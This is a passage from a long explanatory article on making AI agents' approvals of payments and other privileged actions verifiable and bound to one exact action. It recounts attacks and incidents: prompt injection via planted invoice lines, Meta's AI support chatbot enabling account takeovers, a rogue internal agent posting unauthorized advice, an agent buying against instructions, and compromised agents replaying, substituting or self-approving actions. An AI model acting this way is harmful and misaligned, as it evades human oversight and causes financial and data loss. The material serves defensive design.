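Meta and its critics disagree about which accounts were at risk. According to the letter, an attacker could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites security researchers who said that accounts with this protection were vulnerable too. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a software researcher, said the same about one of her own accounts.

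Commentators, including Stack Overflow, call the incident a confused deputy. The term fits the recovery system as a whole, which had the power to reset passwords and used it for people with no right to the accounts. Stack Overflow's proposed fix suits a recovery tool less well, because its sample code changes the recovery address only for someone logged in as the account's owner, and people who need the tool can't log in.

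Independent verification would have to rely on something Meta already had on file. The registered email address was enough for most cases, and Meta says it will fix the check against that address before it relaunches the tool. A working check would have rejected a stranger's address however persuasive the conversation was. An owner who had also lost access to the email account would need some other proof of identity.

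This matters for handoffs because Meta's system already divided the work correctly, with the AI tool taking the request and separate code responsible for verifying it. But the verification did not work, so the separation protected nobody, and Meta took about six weeks to discover the problem. Stack Overflow suggests recording which person, session and prompt led to each action. Someone could then notice the same privileged operation running repeatedly for unrelated accounts.

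### What remains exposed

Even a handoff with working checks leaves several kinds of harm possible. The first to look for is another route to the same effect that bypasses the checks. According to Android Authority, hackers claimed that Meta's initial fix only removed a button from the Instagram app, while the interface behind it still accepted requests. Meta has not confirmed this. In its letter, Meta says it removed the vulnerable code and canceled the outstanding links.

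An agent can also bypass the handoff through a person who acts on its advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes an unrelated incident in which an internal agent posted technical advice to a company forum without authorization. An employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorized staff had access to sensitive company and user data. A gateway in front of the affected systems would have recorded a change made by an employee. Meta would have needed a check on the forum post to stop the agent.

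The rules can also allow harmful actions. Suppose the company lets its accounts agent pay up to EUR 2,000 to any verified supplier without asking. If an injected instruction makes the agent pay Nordholm EUR 1,840 for an invoice that does not exist, the supplier, the account and the amount all pass the checks. An attacker can also split a large payment into several small ones to stay under the limit. The external system can catch the invented invoice by checking for a matching order, but only if someone has connected it to the order records.

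An agent can leak information using only actions that the rules permit. The accounts agent has to read invoices, emails and supplier records, and it can include what it has read in an answer, a web search or an email. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that ScopeGate does not restrict the text that a model returns to its user. Checks on outgoing messages help, but limiting what the agent can read is probably more dependable. To pay invoice 2093, the agent needs Nordholm's record, not the whole supplier list. If the external system can look up the account number, the agent may not need to read that either.

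Finally, a person may approve a harmful action even after reading the request carefully. A manager working with a dishonest supplier may knowingly approve a false invoice, and an honest manager may approve a payment that turns out to be a bad decision. In both cases the external system has worked correctly, because its job is to establish that an authorized person approved that payment. Requiring a second manager to approve large payments makes fraud by one person harder, but it helps less when both managers make the same misjudgment.

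### Does one powerful service concentrate the risk?

A company could reasonably worry that a handoff replaces many small risks with one large one. An external system that can pay, delete and publish is an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it doesn't need to deceive an agent or a manager. The system's errors also affect everything that depends on it, as Meta's faulty comparison did across thousands of accounts.

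The usual reply is that the external system is much smaller than an agent and easier to inspect. ScopeGate's decision procedure, for example, takes about twenty lines to write down and uses no language model, so one person can read all of it and test each rule separately.

But Mellafe Zuvic's own experience shows that a short program can still be wrong. An early version of ScopeGate denied a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. The special value computers use for "not a number" is never greater than anything, so the gate let it through. His test suite found the bug, and he fixed it by requiring the amount to be a finite number within the permitted range. He could identify and repair the exact fault, which supports the reply to some extent, but even a small program needs testing.

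Besides the decision procedure, a working external system needs storage for pending requests, a login for approvers, and a connector for every service it controls. A company that keeps adding connectors may end up with a system as hard to verify as the operating system Anderson criticized in 1972.

Whether a handoff concentrates risk depends on how the company distributed its credentials before. If a single agent that reads text written by strangers already has the bank password, the mailbox and the database key, the risk is already concentrated, and moving the credentials to an external system is a clear improvement. If ten agents each have one narrow credential, putting all ten behind a single gateway creates a new target. That company would probably do better with separate external systems for payments and publishing, or at least with credentials that no single break-in can expose together.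 The encryption in Yu and colleagues' protocol helps because an intruder can read only the secrets in use during the break-in.

The reply therefore seems convincing for a small service with narrow credentials, but much less so for a large one with broad access. If PocketOS had moved its token into a gateway without reducing the token's permissions, the agent could no longer have found it in a file, but anyone who broke into the gateway could still have deleted the same database.

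## Whether the agent's word that an action was approved can be relied on

When the accounts agent requests the payment for invoice 2093, it may add that the manager has approved. The argument against relying on this approval claim is short:

1. The claim reaches the external system through a channel that the agent controls.
2. A mistaken or manipulated agent can send the same words as a correct one.
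3. The claim therefore separates approved requests from unapproved ones only as far as the external system already trusts the agent.

An agent can report in good faith that its owner approved an action when the owner did not. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a preprint on approval steps for agents, recounts three cases in which this could have happened, all from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers spent two weeks attacking agents. In the first, someone copied the owner's display name, and the agent mistook this person for the owner and reassigned administrative access. In the second, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email but asked the owner's account to confirm that the email was genuine, though that account might itself have been compromised. In the third, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and both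 answers came from the outsider who had requested the reset.

The second step holds even if a correct agent adds details, such as the time of the approval and the manager's exact words. A manipulated agent may have read convincing details in the text that misled it, and a model can also invent them. Details do help if the external system looks them up, for example by finding the quoted message on the company's mail server. The evidence then comes from the mail server, and the agent's claim only helps the system find it.

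### How far a claim shifts the odds

Bayes' rule makes the third step exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a request was approved, estimated before the external system considers the agent's claim of approval. The likelihood ratio is the probability that an approved request carries the claim, divided by the probability that an unapproved request carries it. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds that a request with the claim was approved.

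Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent sends 1,000 payment requests, the manager has approved 990 of them, and all 990 carry the agent's claim of approval. The prior odds that a request was approved are 99 to 1. If the ten unapproved requests also carry the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 and the external system can't use the claim to detect any of the ten. If only five of them carry it, the ratio is 2, and the odds that a request with the claim was approved rise to 198 to 1. The external system can then reject the five requests without the claim, but 5 of the 995 claimed approvals are still false.

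The five requests that get through are probably worse than the five that are blocked. An agent that forgot to ask the manager might well send its request without claiming approval, but an agent that was told by a line planted in the invoice that the manager had agreed would include the claim. Requiring a claim therefore catches some careless requests and few deliberate attacks.

An attack can also suddenly change the prior odds that a request was approved. If half of the requests are now unapproved and all of them include the agent's claim of approval, the external system receives the same claim as the day before. An approval record, which the agent cannot create or alter, is much more reliable. In the last row of the table, 1 in 100 unapproved requests has a matching record, perhaps because a thief is using the manager's phone.

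| Invented case, where every approved request carries the evidence | Unapproved requests in 1,000 | Unapproved requests with the evidence | Odds that a request with the evidence is approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, always made | 10 | 10 | 99 to 1 |
| Claim, made for half of the unapproved requests | 10 | 5 | 198 to 1 |
| Claim, always made, during an attack | 500 | 500 | 1 to 1 |
| Approval record, during the same attack | 500 | 5 | 100 to 1 |

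A more careful model would make fewer false claims of approval, which would raise the likelihood ratio (how much more likely the agent is to claim approval when it was given than when it wasn't). But a company that relies on this is still trusting the agent, and the approval was meant to protect the company if the agent was wrong. The ratio for an approval record depends on how reliable the phones, logins and databases behind it are, which the company can test without knowing anything about the model.

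### Which agent, for whom, and whether it may do this

Companies can mistake other evidence for proof that a user approved an action. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service all produce accurate records, but none of these records links the charge to the task the user gave.

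Proof of identity shows which agent is calling, though it can be incomplete, since the retailer may recognize the provider's name without knowing which agent placed the order. Proof of delegation shows whom the agent acts for. In the shirt example, the user may have authorized the agent weeks earlier to use the account, and the access token from that day still permits a purchase. Proof of approval would show that the user accepted this purchase, but in this case there is none. The instruction not to buy never left the agent's provider, so the retailer saw only a usable token.

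For invoice 2093, the external system might know for certain that the request comes from the accounts agent and that this agent works for the finance department. Neither fact is evidence that the manager approved the payment. If the agent digitally signs a message saying that the manager approved it, the signature proves only that the agent made the claim.

Proposed US legislation addresses delegation more directly than approval. According to Luitel, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, directs NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. The bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction for a task to the outcome.

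### What puts an approval out of the agent's reach

Kodathala and colleagues take their test from ordinary logins. A website may ask for a password and a one-time code, but if a user types both into the same fake page, the attacker obtains both at once. The code adds security only if having the password doesn't help the attacker get it. By the same reasoning, an approval is separate evidence only if someone who has taken over the agent still cannot produce it. It fails this test if the agent can do any of the following:

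- Read it, meaning that the agent can observe or reconstruct a response that the external system would accept. A one-time code sent to a mailbox that the agent monitors fails in this way.
- Forge it, meaning that the agent can compute an acceptable response without the approver. This is possible if the manager's signing key is stored on the agent's machine.
- Answer it, meaning that the agent can write to the channel on which the external system expects the approver's reply. A request to "reply yes" in the agent's own chat has this fault.

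The reliability of evidence that an action was approved depends on where the evidence comes from, not what type it is. A passkey is acceptable if it is on the manager's phone, but not if it is on the agent's machine.

### Where proof of an approval can come from

The simplest source is the approval service's own record. If the external system itself asked the manager, it already has her answer. If a separate service collects approvals, the external system can look up her answer over its own connection. OpenClaw is an agent runtime, the software that runs an agent and its tools. Its *Multi-surface operator approvals* describes such a record. Each approval gets one permanent ID and an entry in a database that belongs to OpenClaw's gateway, not to the process that asked for approval. Authorized people can answer from several apps, and the first answer counts.

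A database is good evidence of approval only if the agent can't write to it. Kodathala and colleagues read the code of OpenClaw's release 2026.10.3 and judged that the agent could reach its approvals. But the OpenClaw document describes a design, which that release may not include.

The external system can also ask the approver directly. It should choose the channel itself and take the approver's contact details from the company directory, because an agent that supplies the phone number could route the call to someone else. The two agents that tried to verify a suspect account by asking that same account made a similar mistake.

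Another advantage of a signature from the approver's device is that outsiders can check it later without trusting the company's database. But if the manager has never registered a device, an attacker who registers one in her name can sign as her from then on. The company should therefore register devices in person, or through a login that the agent cannot use.

A rule that the account's owner set earlier, such as one allowing monthly rent payments up to a fixed sum, can take the place of a new approval. UT Austin's slides point out that unattended systems, such as scheduled jobs, have no one to ask. In those cases, an earlier rule may be the only approval available. The external system has to store and apply the rule itself, because an agent's report that a rule covers the payment is just another claim of approval.

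### What the agent may still supply

The agent can help the external system find evidence of approval. In ASU, a gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent whose request needs approval receives only an identifier for the pending request. The agent later submits the identifier, and the gateway looks up whether the manager has approved the request. The identifier gives the agent no authority, but the external system must still check that the approval record covers this payment, because the agent might mistakenly send the identifier for last month's Nordholm invoice.

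Luitel suggests a similar reference number for purchases that involve several companies. It would appear in the records of the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service, so that investigators could match them. The authority for the purchase would come from a separate record of what the user approved, signed by the provider. The signed record is better evidence than a statement by the agent, but the retailer still has to trust the provider to have recorded the approval correctly. Luitel also wants the reference number to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved, since even a random number can link a person's activity across services.

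The agent may also explain why it wants to make the payment, as long as the external system marks the explanation as unverified. ASU puts the explanation in a box labeled untrusted and leaves it out of the data that the approver's device signs. The explanation can save the manager time if it is true, and even a false one does not change what the external system will execute.

The external system should treat a reported refusal differently from a reported approval. If the agent reports that the manager has refused or changed her mind, the system can sensibly stop and ask her. A false report of refusal delays the payment, whereas a false report of approval can cost EUR 1,840. An attacker could still use false refusals to hold up payments, so the manager should be able to correct them quickly.

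### Approvals relayed through several agents

The manager may never deal with the accounts agent. Suppose she tells her assistant agent that the company can pay Nordholm once the goods arrive. The assistant tells a purchasing agent that the invoice is approved, and the purchasing agent tells the accounts agent to pay it. The condition about the goods is missing from the claim that reaches the external system, although no agent meant to deceive anyone.

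With each additional agent, the claim that an action was approved is more likely to be false. If each of the three agents has a hypothetical 1% chance of mistaking something else for an approval, an unapproved invoice has about a 3% chance of arriving with a false claim of approval. An attacker needs to mislead only one of the agents.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats messages that go down such a chain differently from those that come back up. When one Claude agent assigns work to others, called subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so they would normally follow its instructions. The January 2026 edition classes what the subagents send back as "conversational inputs rather than as instructions from a principal," where a principal is someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Claude should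 treat any instructions in those inputs as information, not commands. The document also covers text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator, the company that has deployed Claude. Without verification, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user, but it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution.

Applied to payments, this means that a subagent's message that the manager has approved is a report for the receiving agent to weigh, not an approval. It also suggests that an agent doesn't gain the manager's authority by quoting her. Both points are inferred from general passages, and the January edition states that more detailed guidance on systems with several agents will likely follow. The document guides a model's judgment but cannot enforce anything. Anthropic writes that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse and can rely on operators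 to have independent ones. The external system is such a safeguard, but it can't observe whether the agents in the chain followed their guidelines.

Some agents have authority to approve actions. Overslash, an approval service that has not yet been released, lets an agent resolve a pending approval that its own subagent raised. On every call, the server determines how the two agents are related rather than relying on the name of the tool the caller used. This establishes that the parent agent was entitled to resolve the approval, but not that a person has looked at the payment. The approval record should therefore name the agent as the approver, so that it cannot satisfy a rule that requires the manager's approval. The parent's approval may also be weak evidence, because if both agents use the same model and read the same invoice, a planted line that misleads one may well mislead the other.

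The agents can avoid most of these problems by passing on a reference to the manager's answer instead of their own account of it. The external system then looks up what she approved, including the condition about the goods, regardless of how many agents were involved. Luitel adds that an agent passing authority to another should keep the same task reference and stay within the original limit.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

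In October 2026, the common runtimes did not give developers proof of approval without extra work. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them. They tested nine by running a small program in an isolated environment, with a stand-in for the model so that the results would not depend on a model's behavior. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they only read the code, because it cannot run without a real model. One of the nine, smolagents, has no approval step. Two others have both a general way to ask a person for input and a specific approval gate, and the audit covers each mechanism separately.

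Kodathala and colleagues tested some properties and judged others from source code or documentation. Their counts exclude those judgments.

| Question about the approval step | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it out of the agent's reach? | Follows from where the approval step runs; code review for OpenClaw | No, wherever there is an approval step |
| Does it hold only for the action that the person approved? | Tests of eight approval steps | Yes in three, partly in one, no in four |
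| Does one approval allow only one execution? | Tests of seven | Yes in two; in five, the action can run again if the run returns to an earlier saved state |
| Does it limit how many requests an agent can raise in one run? | Tests of seven | No in all seven |
| Does it produce a signed record that a third party can verify? | Judgment from the software's interfaces | No in all |

The result on the agent's reach depends partly on how the agent is defined. Kodathala and colleagues count the runtime and the machine it runs on as part of the agent, so any approval step inside the agent's own process automatically fails. That standard is right if an attacker has taken over the process. It is stricter than necessary if a model follows a planted instruction but has no tool that reaches the approval step, because the model can't press a button on the manager's screen by producing text.

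The lack of a verifiable record seems more important for a handoff. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned value, such as a yes-or-no flag, in the saved state of the run. Someone who can edit that state can set the flag, and an outsider can't tell afterwards whether a person ever approved. A company that keeps its own protected record may not need a signature for its own decisions, but without one a bank or an auditor would have to take the company's word. The signature must also be one that others can check but can't make themselves. An earlier gateway by Kodathala signed its receipts with a secret key shared between the parties, so anyone who can check such a receipt can also make one, and it can't settle a dispute between the company and its bank.

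The paper is a preprint, and it presents ASU as a defense against the weaknesses that its audit looks for. The audit covers the approval step that each runtime documents, not what developers might add to it. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that developers can close several of the gaps, for example by allowing only a trusted service to resume a paused run. They also wrote test procedures for three widely used commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor) but did not run the tests, so the findings do not extend to those products.

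### When the agent's word may be enough

Companies accept unverified claims from people every day. If a clerk tells a colleague that the manager has approved an order of printer paper, nobody calls the manager to check, because the clerk is usually right, the order is small, and a clerk who invents approvals can lose the job. The first two reasons can also apply to an agent.

The company should then ask the manager only if asking costs less than the average loss from not asking. In the invented case where 5 of 995 claimed approvals are false, suppose that asking costs EUR 2 of the manager's time and always exposes a false claim. The average loss from not asking is the amount at risk multiplied by 5/995, which exceeds EUR 2 when the amount is above EUR 398. For invoice 2093 the average loss is about EUR 9, so the company should ask. For a EUR 40 paper order it is EUR 0.20, or less if the supplier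 takes returns, so asking isn't worth her time.

This reasoning is sound for low-value, reversible actions, but it supports relying on the agent's claim of approval less than it appears to. If the external system accepts every claim below EUR 398, and the agent attaches a claim to every request, the company has in effect stopped requiring approval for small amounts. It might as well put that in its rules and set a daily limit to guard against split payments. The claim is then useful mainly as a reminder, to catch an agent that forgot to ask for approval.

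A company could also argue that its agent has earned trust. To test this, it would have to check a large random sample of the agent's approval claims with the manager. If 100 checks turn up no false claims, the true rate of false claims could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 checks without a false claim. Even then, the result applies to the conditions during the sampling and gives little protection against a new attack.

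Liability is perhaps the better argument for accepting the agent's word. An agent can't be fired, but its provider could agree to cover losses from false approval claims. The company might then reasonably accept the agent's word for larger payments too, up to the amount the provider covers. Payment systems don't automatically include such cover. Luitel notes that AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, creates evidence for disputes but does not specify who bears the loss. To collect from the provider, the company would also have to show that the manager had not approved the payment, which is difficult without reliable approval records. And compensation works better for a lost payment than for a deleted archive or a published secret, where money may not make up for the loss.

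## Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose the external system has a reliable record that the manager approved the payment to Nordholm, using a phone the agent cannot access. The agent then requests a payment with the same supplier, amount and invoice number but a different account number, which it took from a line that a fraudster planted in the invoice. If the record shows only that she approved "the payment to Nordholm," it matches both this request and the one she saw. If it shows that she approved "this session," it matches every request the agent makes until the session ends. In either case, the system finds a genuine approval that matches the request, and the money goes to the fraudster.

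An approval is binding if it is valid only for the exact action that the approver accepted. In their audit, Kodathala and colleagues found several runtimes whose approvals lacked this property. In two of them, the person answers only "approve," and the runtime then executes whatever arguments are in its saved state at that moment. An earlier study had reported this weakness in one of the two, Agno, up to version 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in version 3.1.3, the latest they tested. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it ties each approval to one set of arguments and stops if the arguments differ from the approved ones.

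### The action description and its standard form

Binding starts with an action description, a complete record of one action that includes the operation, the target, the amount and all other arguments. The external system builds it from the agent's request. Here are simplified descriptions of the payment that the manager approved and the payment that the fraudster wants, with invented account numbers:

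```
{"account":"55501234","amount":"1840.00","currency":"EUR",
"expires_at":"2026-10-07T15:30:00Z","invoice":"2093",
"operation":"pay","payee":"Nordholm"}            digest: h1

{"account":"55501235","amount":"1840.00","currency":"EUR",
"expires_at":"2026-10-07T15:30:00Z","invoice":"2093",
"operation":"pay","payee":"Nordholm"}            digest: h2
```

The two payments differ only in the last digit of the account number, but their digests, h1 and h2, are different. An approval tied to h1 therefore does not cover the second payment.

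The descriptions are in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Programs can write the same data in JSON in different ways, such as by reordering the fields or adding spaces, and each version would have its own digest. The external system therefore needs one standard form. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a widely used one. It sorts the field names, removes the spaces between elements and writes each number in only one way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. It also forbids two fields with the same name in one object. Otherwise a description could contain two account numbers, and the approver's screen might show one while the bank used the other. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but several of the designs described below rely on it.

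RFC 8785 standardizes how data are written but does not account for their meaning. The strings "1840" and "1840.00" describe the same amount but give different digests. Two versions of a supplier's name also give different digests if one stores "é" as a single character and the other as "e" followed by an accent. The external system has to resolve such differences before it applies RFC 8785. *Faramesh* (2026), a preprint on controlling agents' actions, sets a design goal that actions with the same meaning should end up in an identical form, whichever framework or protocol the agent used. ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, converts file paths to absolute ones and email addresses to lower case. It accepts at most one amount and one currency per call, and it denies any call with an argument that the tool's specification does not list.

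The more serious error in this step is giving two different payments the same digest, because the manager's approval of one then also covers the other. If two versions of the same payment give different digests, the external system only blocks a legitimate payment or asks the manager again. A rule that treats variants as equal therefore needs more care than one that treats them as different. Executing the stored description also helps, because anything the system dropped while standardizing the request is then missing from the executed action too.

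### What the approver's device signs

ASU, short for Agent Step-Up, computes two digests. With Δ for the action description and SHA-256 for a standard digest function, they are:

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, approval ID, n, g}))

The first digest, h, identifies the action. The second, c, is the message the manager's device signs. It combines h with the ID of this approval, a random one-time number n, and a fixed tag that names the protocol. Its last element, g, is the digest of any standing permission she grants at the same time, and is empty if she grants none. The expiry time is already in Δ, so c covers it too.

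For invoice 2093, the whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The external system turns the agent's request into Δ, adds an expiry time and stores the result.
2. It puts Δ into the standard form and computes h.
3. It generates n and computes c.
4. The manager's device shows her the payment. If she approves, the device signs c.
5. The external system verifies the signature with the public key that she registered earlier, and checks that the approval has not expired.
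6. It marks the approval as used.
7. It executes the stored Δ.

If the agent sends the payment again with the fraudster's account number, the external system computes h2, finds that the manager's signature covers h1, and refuses. It could also safely ignore the new arguments and use the stored description, which still contains the right account.

ASU also gives each part of c its own named field to keep different combinations distinct. If a program simply joined the parts into one string, "12" followed by "3" would look the same as "1" followed by "23," and one signature might cover both.

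A payment approval may need to specify more than the payment. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft proposal to the internet's main standards body, adds the service meant to accept the approval, so that nobody can present it to another service. It also adds a digest of the exact version of the company's rules. If the company then changes its rules to require two managers, an approval signed under the old version no longer satisfies them. The draft is unfinished and comes from a single company, but both additions address real gaps.

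### One use, for a limited time

A signature remains valid after it has been used. If the external system checked nothing else, the agent could present the manager's approval of EUR 1,840 a second time and Nordholm would receive EUR 3,680 in total. The external system therefore has to record which approvals it has used.

The external system must check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a payment request arrive together, both could find the approval unused, and both payments would go out. The system must also keep the record of use where the agent cannot access it. Kodathala and colleagues found repeated executions in five runtimes. These were possible because the approval had no one-time number or expiry of its own, and only the saved state of the run recorded its use.

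A company with two gateways needs one shared record of used approvals because, as Schrock points out, a signed approval cannot by itself show that no other service has already acted on it. If the external system marks an approval as used before paying, a crash between the two steps can leave the approval used but the payment unmade. The system has to handle this case when it recovers.

The expiry time limits how long an unused approval can be misused. Without one, a compromised agent could collect approvals and use them months later. Both Schrock's sample and UT Austin's slides allow 15 minutes. This is too short for a manager who answers the next day, because the system sets the expiry before she signs. A company could allow more time, or have the system issue a new description when she opens the request. A short expiry makes it less likely that something relevant changes after she approves,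 but it doesn't detect changes.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires European banks to tie approvals to specific payments, which it calls dynamic linking. When a customer pays remotely, the bank normally has to obtain an authentication code that results from two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. Article 5 requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

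The regulation does not require a particular technology. Its fourth recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic evidence. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has added that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code.

The regulation does not specify how to identify a payee. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows the code to cover a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, as long as the bank meets the requirements of Article 5. A bank that leaves the number out needs another way to make sure that a change of payee invalidates the approval. The fraudster wants to change the account number in invoice 2093, so the external system should include the whole number in the code.

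For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Under this rule, the amounts for two payees could change without affecting the code if the total stayed the same. A full action description would list each payment separately. The regulation also lets banks skip these checks for certain corporate payment systems if the authorities consider them equally secure, so the rule may not apply to a company's payments.

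Yu and colleagues, who designed SUDP, consider bank procedures of this kind the closest precedent for approving an agent's operations. But they note that these procedures assume the payer deals directly with trusted software, whereas an agent sits between the manager and the payment. Agents also do much more than make payments, so a rule that covers only the amount and payee is not enough. Approval of an email, for example, would have to cover every recipient, the text and the attachments.

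### What OAuth and CIBA leave to the implementer

Many companies already run login systems based on OAuth, a family of standards in which a server issues tokens that let one program act on an account held elsewhere. An ordinary token might grant a permission as broad as "make payments." Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension, lets a program describe the permission it is requesting in structured fields, which could include the payee, account number and amount.

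CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a 2021 OpenID Foundation specification, lets the server ask the approver for permission on a separate device, such as her phone, instead of through the program requesting it. Using both specifications, the server can ask the manager to approve EUR 1,840 for Nordholm and, once she approves, issue a token for that payment. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the login provider Auth0 already offers this combination for agents.

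The combination leaves three problems to the implementer. One is that the program asking for permission also writes the details of the request, so an agent that asks on its own behalf can leave some out. A handoff avoids this if the external system sends the request and takes the details from its stored description of the action.

The result is also a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. Yu and colleagues object that Rich Authorization Requests still leave the token with the requester. The external system would have to keep the token away from the agent and ensure it works only once. The service that accepts the token must also compare each call with the approved details, because a precise permission has no effect if the bank checks only that the token is genuine.

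Finally, the manager's device does not sign the details, because the server issues the token after she answers. Schrock points out that Rich Authorization Requests do not produce a named person's signature that others can verify later. These standards are a reasonable starting point for a company that doesn't have to prove its approvals to outsiders.

### Microsoft's design and Agent Step-Up

Two designs from 2026 include more of these checks. Microsoft accepted one of them in June as ADR 0030, an architecture decision record for its Agent Governance Toolkit. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the design computes a digest of the whole action under RFC 8785, uses up the approval at execution and denies the action if any check fails. It also records each step in a log where each entry contains a digest of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. A language model may advise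 on a request, but its output cannot count as a human approval.

Kodathala and colleagues ran the toolkit's code and consider it the strongest outside design they tested. The toolkit rejected an action whose arguments had changed after approval, and adding a recipient changed the digest. But ADR 0030 does not include the approver's signature over the action, and it lets whoever installs the toolkit decide where the approval takes place. It therefore ties the approval to the action but gives an outsider no way to verify who approved it.

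ASU adds that signature with a passkey on the approver's phone. In an ordinary passkey login, a website sends the phone a random challenge, and the passkey signs it together with the site's address. ASU uses c as the challenge, so a standard login also signs one action. The gateway sends the approval page to the phone without going through the agent.

The gateway normally executes the approved action itself. When another service performs the action, the gateway can instead issue a short-lived signed token containing the digest, the name of the intended service, an expiry time and a one-time ID. The service has to check all four.

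Kodathala and colleagues do not claim that the basic method is new. They describe ASU's action description, one-time use and log as essentially the same as those in ADR 0030, and SUDP also has a passkey sign a digest of the operation. Their paper mostly contributes attacks, measurements and proofs. The checks take little computing time. On a laptop, ASU typically verified a passkey approval in 3.4 milliseconds, excluding network delays and the person's decision time.

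### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In the model, a completely hostile agent chooses every call, reads everything the gateway returns and sees every signature. The number of sessions is unlimited, so the results are not restricted to a few test cases.

The proofs rely on three assumptions:

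- **Reading the right text:** The manager decides from the gateway's own description of the action and ignores the agent's explanation.
- **Closed registration:** Only the person who holds the device can register the first passkey in the manager's name.
- **An honest page:** The page shows the same action that it asks the device to sign.

Some properties need all three assumptions and others need fewer.

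| Property that Tamarin verified | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The manager approved the action before it was executed | All three |
| Her device signed the digest of the executed action | Closed registration |
| Anyone with her public key can verify which digest her device signed | Closed registration |
| One approval causes at most one execution | None of the three |

To test whether the assumptions were necessary, Kodathala and colleagues removed them one at a time, and Tamarin found an attack each time. If the manager relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to a friend while requesting a payment of 500 to an attacker. The manager's signature is genuine and correctly covers the payment of 500. If registration is open, the agent can register its own passkey and use it to approve its requests.

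They also modeled weaker approvals. An approval of the whole session could still be limited to one use, but it failed the tests for binding, so a system that marks approvals as used may still execute the wrong action.

Tamarin checked 53 statements and gave the expected answer for each. Some of these were about weakened designs that were supposed to fail, so ASU has fewer than 53 proven properties. These proofs are stronger evidence than SUDP's, which Yu and colleagues wrote by hand, because others can rerun the published models. However, they apply to a model of ASU, not to its roughly 5,600 lines of Python. The model assumes that different descriptions always produce different digests. It also leaves out expiry times, so the proofs don't show that the gateway rejects late approvals.

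### Trials of substitution and replay

Kodathala and colleagues also ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a compromised agent attacked ASU and several other forms of approval. They simulated the approvers and the passkey in software and counted an attack as successful only if it changed a mock record of payments, files and messages.

Four of the attacks took place after a genuine approval. In the first, the agent substituted different arguments. In the second, it reused an approval that had already been spent. In the third, what a name referred to changed after approval, so that a file path led to a different file at execution. In the fourth, the agent extended a standing grant, an approval given in advance for a class of actions, to a new recipient. The trials used a simulated approver that reads the main fields but sometimes misses a change. All four attacks succeeded in every trial when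 the approval covered the session, and none succeeded against ASU.

One-time codes gave only partial protection. Attacks that substituted arguments or redirected file paths succeeded every time, because a code that the manager reads out or types in does not specify which action it is for. Simpler designs that tied the approval to the action without using a passkey also stopped substitution, replay and redirected file paths, so this protection came from binding the approval to the action, not from the phone. These designs let the new recipient through in 20% of trials, because it arrived as an ordinary request and the simulated approver sometimes missed the change.

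The trials mainly show that the code works as intended, since a system that executes only the stored description has no step at which a new account number could enter. The agent used one prepared technique in each scenario, and a more persistent attacker might find a weakness that none of these techniques tested. The trials also did not measure how often a real manager would approve a fraudulent payment that the system described correctly.

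### Fields that the description leaves out

A digest protects only what is in the description. If the external system leaves the account number out of the description, the two payments above have the same digest, and every later check passes. ASU helps by refusing unlisted arguments, so a new field in the bank's software causes an error until someone adds it to the specification. This refusal doesn't help with values the bank fills in. If the description contains no payment date and the bank chooses one, the manager has not approved that date.

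The description can also contain a name that later refers to something else, as the trials with file paths showed. If it says "Nordholm's account on file" instead of giving the account number, someone could change the supplier record between approval and payment without changing the digest. The external system should therefore look up the account number before the manager approves, and put it in the description.

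A company may have good reason not to show a value to everyone who handles the approval. Schrock allows the description to contain a digest of a sensitive value, computed with added random data so that nobody can guess the value and compare digests. The system that makes the payment must be able to compute the same digest from the real account number. This keeps the approval tied to that account, but a manager who sees only the digest cannot tell whether the account is the right one.

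### Numbers that programs write differently

Two programs can compute different digests for the same amount. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in Microsoft's toolkit, which writes decimal numbers the way Python does instead of following RFC 8785. Three of five sample numbers would have given a different digest in a checker written in another language. This false mismatch makes the system block a correct action, but doesn't make it allow a wrong one.

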